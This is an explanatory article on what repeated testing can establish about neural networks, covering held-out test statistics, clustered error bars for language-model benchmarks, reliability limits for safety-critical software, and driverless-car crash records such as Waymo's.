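# Train-and-test evaluation of neural networks: what repeated testing can and cannot verify

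## What is brute-force testing of a neural network?

Brute-force testing of a neural network means running it on many examples, adjusting and retraining it, and running it again, without analyzing how it computes its outputs. This is the usual way to develop a network. The term is descriptive and has no formal definition.

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, often one that flattens out at both ends. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a steering angle or the name of an object in a photograph. The same layout of units can recognize handwriting with one set of weights and be useless with another.

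Training is the search for a good set of weights. In supervised training, an engineer supplies inputs paired with desired outputs. A program computes the network's outputs, measures how far they are from the desired ones (commonly as the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences), and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error drops below a chosen limit, a chosen number of rounds has passed, or the error stops falling. If all learning happens during development, the weights stay fixed afterwards. Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that such a network is then deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

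Nobody writes down a rule such as "a stop sign is red and has eight sides". The engineer chooses the data, the layout of the units and the measure of error, and training sets the weights from those. Conventional safety engineering relies on an auditor being able to pick a requirement and find the code that implements it, which works for ordinary flight software but not for a neural network. Collins Aerospace (2023), a supplier of aircraft systems, says in a presentation on machine learning that neither the weights and neurons of a network nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements. The company also rejects structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, because a neural network reaches 100% too easily. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so one picture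 can run every line. Since the code can be correct even when the network is wrong, testers have to check the network's outputs.

### The train-and-test loop

Suppose a team has 100,000 photographs of road signs, each with a label from a human annotator. It splits them into, say, 80,000 for training, 10,000 for a validation set and 10,000 for a test set that plays no part in training. After training the network, the team measures its accuracy on the validation set and uses the result to choose the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes how training then resumes and the cycle repeats until the network reaches the desired accuracy on the validation set or the permitted number of passes runs out. The team then runs the network on the test set and considers it fit for deployment if it classifies enough of those photographs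 correctly.

If it does not, the team changes something, for example by collecting more photographs of the signs that the network confuses or by making the network larger, and then repeats the loop.

Zhang and Li list six phases in the development of a neural network: formulating the requirements, selecting the data, selecting the architecture, training, testing, and acceptance by the customer. The loop covers the middle four. Verification and validation, as engineers use the terms, also cover the first and last. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that the system and the requirements themselves serve the intended use. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in the NASA guide *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, give the engineers' usual slogans for them, "Build the Product Right" and "Build the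 Right Product". Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that these high-level definitions do not change when a system contains AI.

In machine learning, a "validation set" is a batch of examples used to choose settings. A network can score well on it without anyone having validated the network in the engineering sense, which means checking that it meets the need it was built for. For example, a sign classifier might reach 99% on its validation set when the car actually needed the distance to the sign.

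Scoring also requires a way to decide whether an output is correct, which testers call the test oracle. For the road signs, it is the annotator's label. For a car's path through a crowded street, or a paragraph of advice, several outputs may be acceptable and nobody has a list of the right ones. Pullum cites a 2019 survey of engineers in which the lack of an oracle was among the top attributes that make machine learning hard to engineer. Where an oracle exists, its mistakes affect the score, since a correct answer is counted as an error if the label is wrong.

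A score also depends on the input distribution, which is how often each kind of input appears. For example, the sign classifier might be right 99% of the time by day and 80% of the time at night. If 2% of the test photographs show night scenes, the test score is 98.6%. If the car does 40% of its driving at night, the same network's accuracy in use is 91.4%.

The team could expect the test score to hold on the road if the test examples were independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs in use. This is the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, call a shared distribution for training and testing the classical assumption of machine learning, and say it implies deployment under the same conditions as training. They add that real applications often violate it. In driving, a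 change in the weather or the camera set-up is enough. Independence can also fail, and this is harder to notice. Ten thousand frames from a single drive, for example, are not independent, because they show much the same street again and again.

### A flight-control network on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used this loop where errors could destroy an aircraft. The project aimed to build a controller that could keep an aeroplane flyable after a failure such as a jammed rudder. Such a controller needs stability coefficients and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the forces and turning moments on the aircraft respond to its attitude, motion and control surfaces. Mackall and colleagues describe the flight test of a pre-trained network that approximated 26 of these numbers on an experimental F-15. The network had to fit into 512 kilobytes of permanent memory and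 run about 40 times a second. Their guide also includes a sample specification that lists 44 outputs and 34 training sets.

The training data came from an existing aerodynamic database. Each record held three to five inputs, such as Mach number, altitude and angle of attack, and the correct coefficient. Training sets ranged from about 500 to 100,000 records. In the guide's sample, at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the training records have sideslip angles (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side) of 0, 2, 5, 7.5, 10 degrees and higher. The test points are between these, at 3.5, 6.25, 8.75 degrees and so on. Because the engineers had a detailed simulation of the vehicle, they could generate large training and test sets.

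A network can match every training record while its output still swings widely between them. Only test points in those gaps can reveal this kind of failure, so it is sensible to place some there.

The sample also shows that such points may add little new information about the aeroplane. The coefficient is 0.00093 at 5 degrees of sideslip and −0.001758 at 7.5 degrees, which average to −0.000414. The test value halfway between them, at 6.25 degrees, is −0.000415. The neighbouring test values agree with their own averages about as closely. At least in these rows, then, the test mainly confirms that the network interpolates almost linearly between training points. If the database were wrong about the aircraft, the network could reproduce the error and still pass. To deal with such errors, the designers planned for a separate program to estimate the coefficients from sensor readings in flight,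 and for a second network, which kept learning in the air, to correct the discrepancy.

The engineers compared the network's outputs with the desired values and calculated the minimum, maximum and average error. The sample specification limits the maximum error in any coefficient to 15% and the average to 5%. Both limits are needed. Mackall and colleagues warn that a low mean squared error does not mean that the network has been trained adequately over the whole envelope, the range of flight conditions it has to cover. For example, if 999 of 1,000 test points were off by 1% and one was off by 60%, the average error would be under 1.1%, well within its limit, but the maximum would be four times its limit.

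The average error is taken over points in a table, so a corner of the flight envelope that the aircraft hardly ever flies in counts as much as a cruising condition with equally many points. It therefore does not estimate the average error over an hour of flying. For that, the engineers would have needed test points that follow the input distribution, with each condition represented in proportion to how often it occurs in real flights.

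The guide's rule of thumb is that the number of training patterns should be about the number of weights divided by the error allowed, or 100 patterns per weight for a 1% error. A small network with three inputs, ten units in its middle layer and one output has 40 connection weights, so it would need 4,000 patterns for a 1% error or 800 for 5%. The rule covers only the quantity of data. Mackall and colleagues state separately that the data must cover the entire domain and represent what the network will meet in testing or in production, and there is no formula for checking this.

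The engineers' most cautious decision was to operate the network in a smaller flight envelope than the one in which they had trained and tested it, which kept it away from the edges of its data. The sample specification gives the range of the training data as Mach 0.2 to 1.6 and 5,000 to 50,000 feet, and excludes landing and thrust vectoring (steering by turning the engine nozzles). The software replaced out-of-range inputs with the nearest limit, so at Mach 1.7 the network would have received 1.6 and returned the coefficient for that speed.

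Some of the networks had shown large errors in parts of the range, or had grown too big, so the engineers cut those regions out of the envelope. Unusually, they changed the range a network had to cover instead of changing the network. This is sound practice as long as everyone knows the new limits, but according to the specification, no data exist on which networks had their envelopes reduced.

NASA flew this network as software for experimental vehicles, after testing it in a series of increasingly realistic simulators. The guide treats its specification as only part of what a network for a manned flight vehicle would need.

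### Why brute force is not exhaustive

"Brute force" might suggest trying every input, which is nearly possible for a network with only three. A laptop can quickly run through about 3.4 million combinations, enough to cover these ranges: Mach 0.2 to 1.6 in steps of 0.01, angle of attack from −4 to 20 degrees in steps of 0.1, and sideslip from 0 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.1. Adding altitude in steps of 100 feet and rudder deflection up to 30 degrees in steps of 0.1 raises the count to about 470 billion, which would take about five days at a million evaluations a second. Values between the steps would remain untested, but engineers can check that the output changes smoothly there, as Mackall and colleagues recommend.

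Brute-force testing is impractical even for small images. A picture of 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2<sup>64</sup> forms, about 18 billion billion. Testing all of them at a billion pictures a second would take about 585 years. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, large enough for one handwritten digit, can take 256<sup>784</sup> forms, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Even a test set of ten billion such pictures would cover a negligible fraction of them.

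Nearly all of those pictures are grey static that no camera will ever record, and testing would not be worthwhile otherwise. The team only needs the network to be right on pictures that occur. The team cannot list them all, but it can collect a sample, which is informative about the rest to the extent that the i.i.d. assumption holds. Brute-force testing is therefore a form of sampling, however many examples it uses.

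Whether testing on a sample is enough depends on how the network will be used. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, judged traditional testing adequate in most instances for accepting a neural network. They judged the standard training-and-testing approach insufficient for reliably certifying complex safety-critical and mission-critical systems, such as adaptive flight controllers and nuclear reactor controllers, and wanted verification of these systems to be as rigorous as it is for common programming. Part of their reasoning was that engineers often regard a trained network as a black box whose response may not be predictable, and that testing it on data similar to the training data is one of the few checks available. The problem is worse for networks that keep learning in operation, because they change after passing the test. Their conclusion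 is a judgement about what certification should require and does not rest on a count of tested networks that failed. They also acknowledged that none of the experimental alternatives had yet become dominant.

Later writers on safety-critical software took a similar view. Zhang and Li reported in 2019 that the version of IEC 61508 then in force, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, did not recommend AI techniques and so could not be used to verify control software built on neural networks. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues consider networks that compress data for aircraft computers with little storage, a task similar to the F-15 network's. They write that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless they can be exhaustively verified as safe. A dense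 sweep and a smoothness check go some way towards meeting that requirement for a network with three inputs, but no number of test pictures will do so for a network that takes camera images, where the assurance would have to come from mathematical proof.

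## What does a held-out test score establish?

A held-out test can establish, at a stated level of confidence, that a network's error rate in use lies within a known distance of its error rate on the test. This holds only if the team fixed the network before looking at the test examples, and the examples are independent draws from the inputs the network will receive in use. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves the result for every classifier, meaning any function that sorts inputs into classes. The proof uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the test requires no understanding of how the network works, and a network with a trillion weights needs no more test examples than one with forty.

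A test score's margin of error depends on how many examples the team draws, not on how many possible inputs there are. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

Training examples cannot serve as test examples, because a network can classify them all correctly by memorizing them. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples. A team that tries many networks on one test set and keeps the best one breaks this rule. Langford calls independent sampling the "only unverifiable assumption", and some sensible tests do not satisfy it. The F-15 test points, for example, do not support a confidence bound for flight, because NASA's engineers did not draw them at random.

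### From a count of errors to an interval

Let *p* be the network's true error rate, the share of inputs it gets wrong in use. The team tests *n* examples and counts *k* errors. Each example is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability *p*. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, shows that *k* then follows the binomial distribution with mean *np*, and that the test error rate *k*/*n* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 1% and *n* is 10,000, the test error rate typically differs from *p* by about 0.1 percentage points.

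The team does not know *p*, so it needs a statement that holds whatever *p* is. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, provides one:

P(|*k*/*n* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

The left side is the probability that the test error rate misses the true one by ε or more, and exp is the exponential function. The team picks δ, the share of the time that it is willing to be wrong, which is usually 5%. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin, where ln is the natural logarithm:

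ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

Suppose the road-sign classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The true error rate is therefore between 0 and 2.4%, with 95% confidence.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, obtained a tighter interval from the binomial distribution itself. Its upper end, *p*<sub>U</sub>, is the true error rate at which a test would produce *k* or fewer errors with probability only δ/2:

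Σ<sub>*j*=0…*k*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sub>U</sub><sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup> = δ/2

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* examples are the errors. Each term of the sum is the probability of exactly *j* errors. The lower end, *p*<sub>L</sub>, satisfies the same equation with *p*<sub>L</sub> in place of *p*<sub>U</sub> and the sum taken from *k* to *n*. For 100 errors in 10,000 examples, the interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%.

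Hoeffding's margin is so much wider because the inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1. It therefore has to allow for an error rate of 50%, where test results vary most. For poor classifiers the two methods nearly agree. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100, the 90% confidence interval is 26% to 50% with Hoeffding's inequality and 30% to 47% with the binomial formula. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when a test gives partial credit. According to MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, it holds for any independent quantities with fixed limits, whereas the binomial formula needs answers that are either right or wrong.

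The 95% describes the method. If 1,000 teams each tested a network in this way, we would expect no more than about 50 to get an interval that missed the true error rate, and no team could tell from its own result whether it was one of them. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true error rate at least as often as the stated level, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. However, the intervals are often wider than they need to be.

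If the classifier makes no errors on the 10,000 images, its true error rate may still be above zero. A network with error rate *p* makes no errors on *n* examples with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and says it works for *n* above 30. For the classifier, it gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.03%, or 300 errors per million images. Showing that errors are much rarer than that takes far more examples.

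### What the average leaves out

The bound applies to the share of inputs that the network misreads and does not guarantee that it will read any single input correctly. A network with fixed weights that misreads a photograph will misread it every time. The team knows that about 1% of photographs are like this, but not which ones. The 1% figure no longer applies if somebody picks photographs to fool the network.

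The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test images show signs partly covered in snow, and that the classifier reads 60 of these correctly, along with 9,840 of the other 9,900. Its accuracy is 99% overall and 99.4% on clean signs, but 60% on snowy ones. The snowy images make up 1% of the test and account for 40% of the errors. The overall score would still be 99% if the classifier had misread every snowy sign and no others. In general, the error rate in a group can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the data.

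A team that has marked the snowy images can score them separately, but 100 images give only a rough estimate. The exact 95% interval for 60 correct answers out of 100 runs from about 50% to 70%. For a margin of 3 points, the team would need roughly 1,000 snowy images, which means about 100,000 images drawn at random. Photographing snowy signs specifically is cheaper, as long as the team then gives them a weight of 1% in the overall score. A team that checks 20 groups should also expect about one of its intervals to miss the group's true score if each has a 5% chance of doing so. Reducing that chance to 0.25% per group keeps the chance of any miss at or below 5%, but makes the intervals wider. These methods help only with groups that somebody has thought to mark.

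A plain error rate also counts all mistakes equally. If 10 of the 100 errors were missed stop signs and the other 90 confused one tourist sign with another, the score would be the same as if the numbers were reversed. The team can weight the errors, say 100 for a missed stop sign and 1 for any other error, and the average weighted error per image is then 0.109. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but the margin grows with the largest possible weight, to about 1.4, more than ten times the average. The team learns more by bounding the rate of missed stop signs separately. With 10 in 10,000 images, the exact interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%.

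*p* is only the rate at which the network's answers fail the test oracle's check. If the oracle compares the name of the sign with a label, the bound does not cover the network's response time or whether it placed the sign on the correct side of the road. It also no longer holds if the input distribution changes, for example because the car moves to a country with more snow, and the old test results would not reveal the change.

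### Related test examples count for less

Independence often fails in a milder way when test examples come in groups, such as frames from one drive or questions about one passage of text. If the network does badly on one example, it will probably do badly on the others in its group, so another example from the same group adds less information than one from a new group.

Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples in each group and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. ρ is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the network always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 10,000 road images were 100 frames from each of 100 drives and ρ were only 0.1, the design effect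 would be 10.9. The effective sample size would be about 920, and the interval would be roughly three times as wide as for 10,000 independent images.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this matters for language models, using models from his employer, Anthropic. The standard error, an estimate of the standard deviation of a test score, is usually calculated as if the questions were independent. Miller's clustered version adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group, which is positive when the model scores above its average on both or below it on both. He compared the two versions on three benchmarks (published sets of test questions). DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics problem in several languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of Miller's ratio of the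 clustered standard error to the usual one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

When questions share a passage, a benchmark's effective sample size can be smaller than its number of questions. The reduction is small for RACE-H but nearly nine-tenths for DROP, so a team cannot guess the correction just from knowing that questions share a passage.

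The effect can be even larger in a small test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems that a program generates from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants of each of 10 templates. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which makes those 100 variants equivalent to about 13 independent problems. Programming tasks from the same software repository were much less alike, so 40 tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 chosen at random.

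Correcting for groups after the test is difficult when there are only a few. Qiu tried resampling whole groups from the test set, a method closely related to Miller's. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other results, such as earlier evaluations on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. These intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time when the score was the average success of single attempts. The method worked less well when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

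### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Miller wrote his paper because developers usually published benchmark scores without error bars and printed the highest in bold. He recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. His analysis treats the questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary population. This is a reasonable way to estimate whether a model would do as well on more questions of the same kind. But the questions do not come from users' requests, so the error bar does not cover the difference between the benchmark and actual use.

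Miller computes the interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. They found such intervals in published results on tests of 15 and 20 questions, along with others that extended past 100%. Langford made the same complaint in 2005 about classifiers with very few test errors.

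Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. This error is modest, and much smaller than the one Qiu found from ignoring templates, but it was larger on smaller tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

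Most readers of benchmark scores want to know which of two models is better. Miller advises giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one, which cancels out the difficulty that a question poses for both. In an example with plausible but invented figures, he calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. Many specialized benchmarks are far smaller.

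Language models add further noise because they usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing error bars, one model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The paper links Miller's threefold figure to repeated answers, although Miller measured it on questions grouped by passage. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In another of his invented examples, which has 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Further answers would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

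## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

A network that makes no errors on 10,000 test images may still have an error rate of up to 0.03%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often the network runs. If it handles ten inputs a second, as a flight controller might, a rate of 0.03% means an error about every five and a half minutes, or more than 100 on a ten-hour flight.

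Safety requirements usually limit failures per hour or per mission, so engineers have to convert. Let *p* be the probability of failure on one input, *K* the number of inputs per hour and *t* the length of the mission in hours. The mission succeeds only if the system handles all *Kt* inputs correctly, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*Kt*</sup>. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

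*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*Kt*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*Ktp*</sup>

The approximation on the right is the exponential failure model. Under this model, a system that has run for a thousand hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. The model suits software better than machinery, because software does not wear out.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) applies the model to systems whose failure could kill people. Designers of such systems have traditionally asked for a failure probability between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> over missions of one to ten hours. A system that takes ten inputs a second meets the 10<sup>−9</sup> target over ten hours only if *p* is at most 2.78 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, or one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. The 0.03% bound from the image test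 is about 100 billion times that limit.

This calculation treats every wrong output as a failure of the whole system. But an aircraft can often recover from a bad command that lasts a tenth of a second. A network that misreads one video frame will also probably misread the next few, so separate failures are rarer than wrong outputs. Allowing for this might relax the requirement by a factor of a thousand or more, but most of the gap would remain.

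### Waiting for a failure

The direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the system under real conditions and count failures. Under the exponential model, a system with a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> per ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of

μ = 10 / (−ln(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)) ≈ 10<sup>10</sup> hours

If engineers run *n* copies at once and replace each one that fails, they can expect to wait μ*r*/*n* hours for *r* failures. Butler and Finelli calculated the wait for a single failure:

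| Copies on test | Expected hours | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.14 million |
| 10 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 114,000 |
| 100 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 114 |

One failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a convincing test would take even longer. According to Butler and Finelli, budgets for fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten copies. Extra copies of a neural network cost little, but they help only if each one meets different conditions, since 10,000 copies that process the same recorded flight provide only as much evidence as one flight.

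Running the tests faster than real time helps most with systems that receive few inputs. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system acts once a day, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. Flight controllers need at least about ten inputs a second, and their designers can do little to lower that rate.

### Repairs and backups

When a system fails during testing, engineers usually find the fault, repair it and test again, and the time between failures tends to grow. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these times and predicts the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has yet tested for long. If such predictions were accurate enough, they could replace some of the testing.

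Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. On their fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. But testers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault would cause one about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

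These figures also assume that the curve still holds at failure rates 11 orders of magnitude below the last observation. Growth models can still be useful for frequent events. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of disengagements, when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's self-driving test cars.

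Backups are another possible shortcut. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could measure each program's failure rate by testing and use it to calculate the system's much lower rate.

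The result depends almost entirely on whether the programs fail independently. At one input a second, the probability of a system failure within an hour is about 10<sup>−8</sup> if they do, and could be as high as 1% if they do not. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Although such an experiment can refute independence for unreliable programs, it cannot confirm independence for very reliable ones, because joint failures could be too rare to observe. If they occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any. Independence looks especially doubtful for neural networks that have learned from the same data.

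### How far the limits have moved

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. Some equipment in civil aircraft had to fail less than once in a billion hours, and they doubted that anyone could demonstrate this before the equipment entered service. Combining evidence from reliability growth models, long tests, redundancy and good engineering practice supported stronger claims than any one of them alone, but often still fell short by several orders of magnitude. Society would then have to decide whether to do without such systems, accept them with limited confidence, or set a weaker requirement, at least for their early years in service.

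Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their earlier argument about the limits of testing still held two decades later. Some requirements had become stricter. For example, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier plant, Sizewell B. They denied claims by some later writers that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

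Computers have become fast enough to simulate very long tests. A computer that runs a small network a million times a second would need about 11 years for 360 trillion inputs, and 100 such computers would need about six weeks. This speed largely removes the statistical obstacle, but others remain. Recorded flights supply only ten inputs per second of flying, so a simulator would have to generate nearly all the inputs, in realistic proportions. The test oracle would also have to be extremely reliable, because even one mistake in a trillion verdicts would hide real failures or report false ones at the rate the test is meant to measure. Littlewood and Strigini write that doubts about the oracle and the software that runs the test become more important than the number of tests.

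*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing of safety software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

### How many miles for a driverless car?

Matching human drivers is a much lower standard than the one for aircraft equipment. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the policy research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they meet that standard.

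Let *R* be a car's reliability, the probability that it completes a mile without a failure, in this case a death. As in the rule of three, a tester sets the chance that a car exactly at the limit completes *n* miles without one, *R<sup>n</sup>*, equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the desired confidence. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 1 − 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, *n* is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation holds only if there are no deaths during the test.

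Estimating the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. For rare independent events, a count of *x* has a standard deviation of about √*x*, so the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. A 20% margin requires about 96 events. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common. The last row of their results gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20% over human drivers.

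| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To detect a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

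Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before the public started using self-driving cars, test-driving alone could not show that they were safe in terms of deaths and injuries. At the time, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

### What the record shows now

Google's project became Waymo, whose fleet has since driven much farther than 100 test cars would be expected to. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is more than every distance RAND calculated for injuries and crashes, and just less than the shortest distance it calculated for deaths.

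Over this distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 180 instead of 1,020. Chance has little effect on counts this large, so the main question is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo weights the human crash rate by the parts of each city in which its cars drive. It also raises the rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would be roughly 74%.

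Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), handled the reporting problem differently. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

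The study's analysis is independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and reported the crashes, as federal rules required. Judging which crashes a person would have reported is also subjective. However, the choice of method seems to affect the crash rates more than the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.49, but the two reductions are almost the same. Injuries were lower partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes were empty.

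The Austin result shows how little a short record can establish. Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than the human rate according to the preprint, and 4% higher according to IIHS's press release about the study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a difference that comes from rounding. Both figures are based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. An exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

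Fatal crashes are still difficult to compare. In IIHS's data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each crash once for every vehicle involved. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about one over their 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

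Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would give about six. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer, so even two would be too many to show an improvement with 95% confidence. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, its figures imply about three, compared with 58 for human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious harm in general, but the death rate remains uncertain.

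### Evidence that arrives after deployment

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove 74,000 miles there that year with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers in the area would have had about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would have been almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers. The cars had also driven many test miles with trained operators ready to take over, but the crash record from those miles measures the combined safety of the car and the operator.

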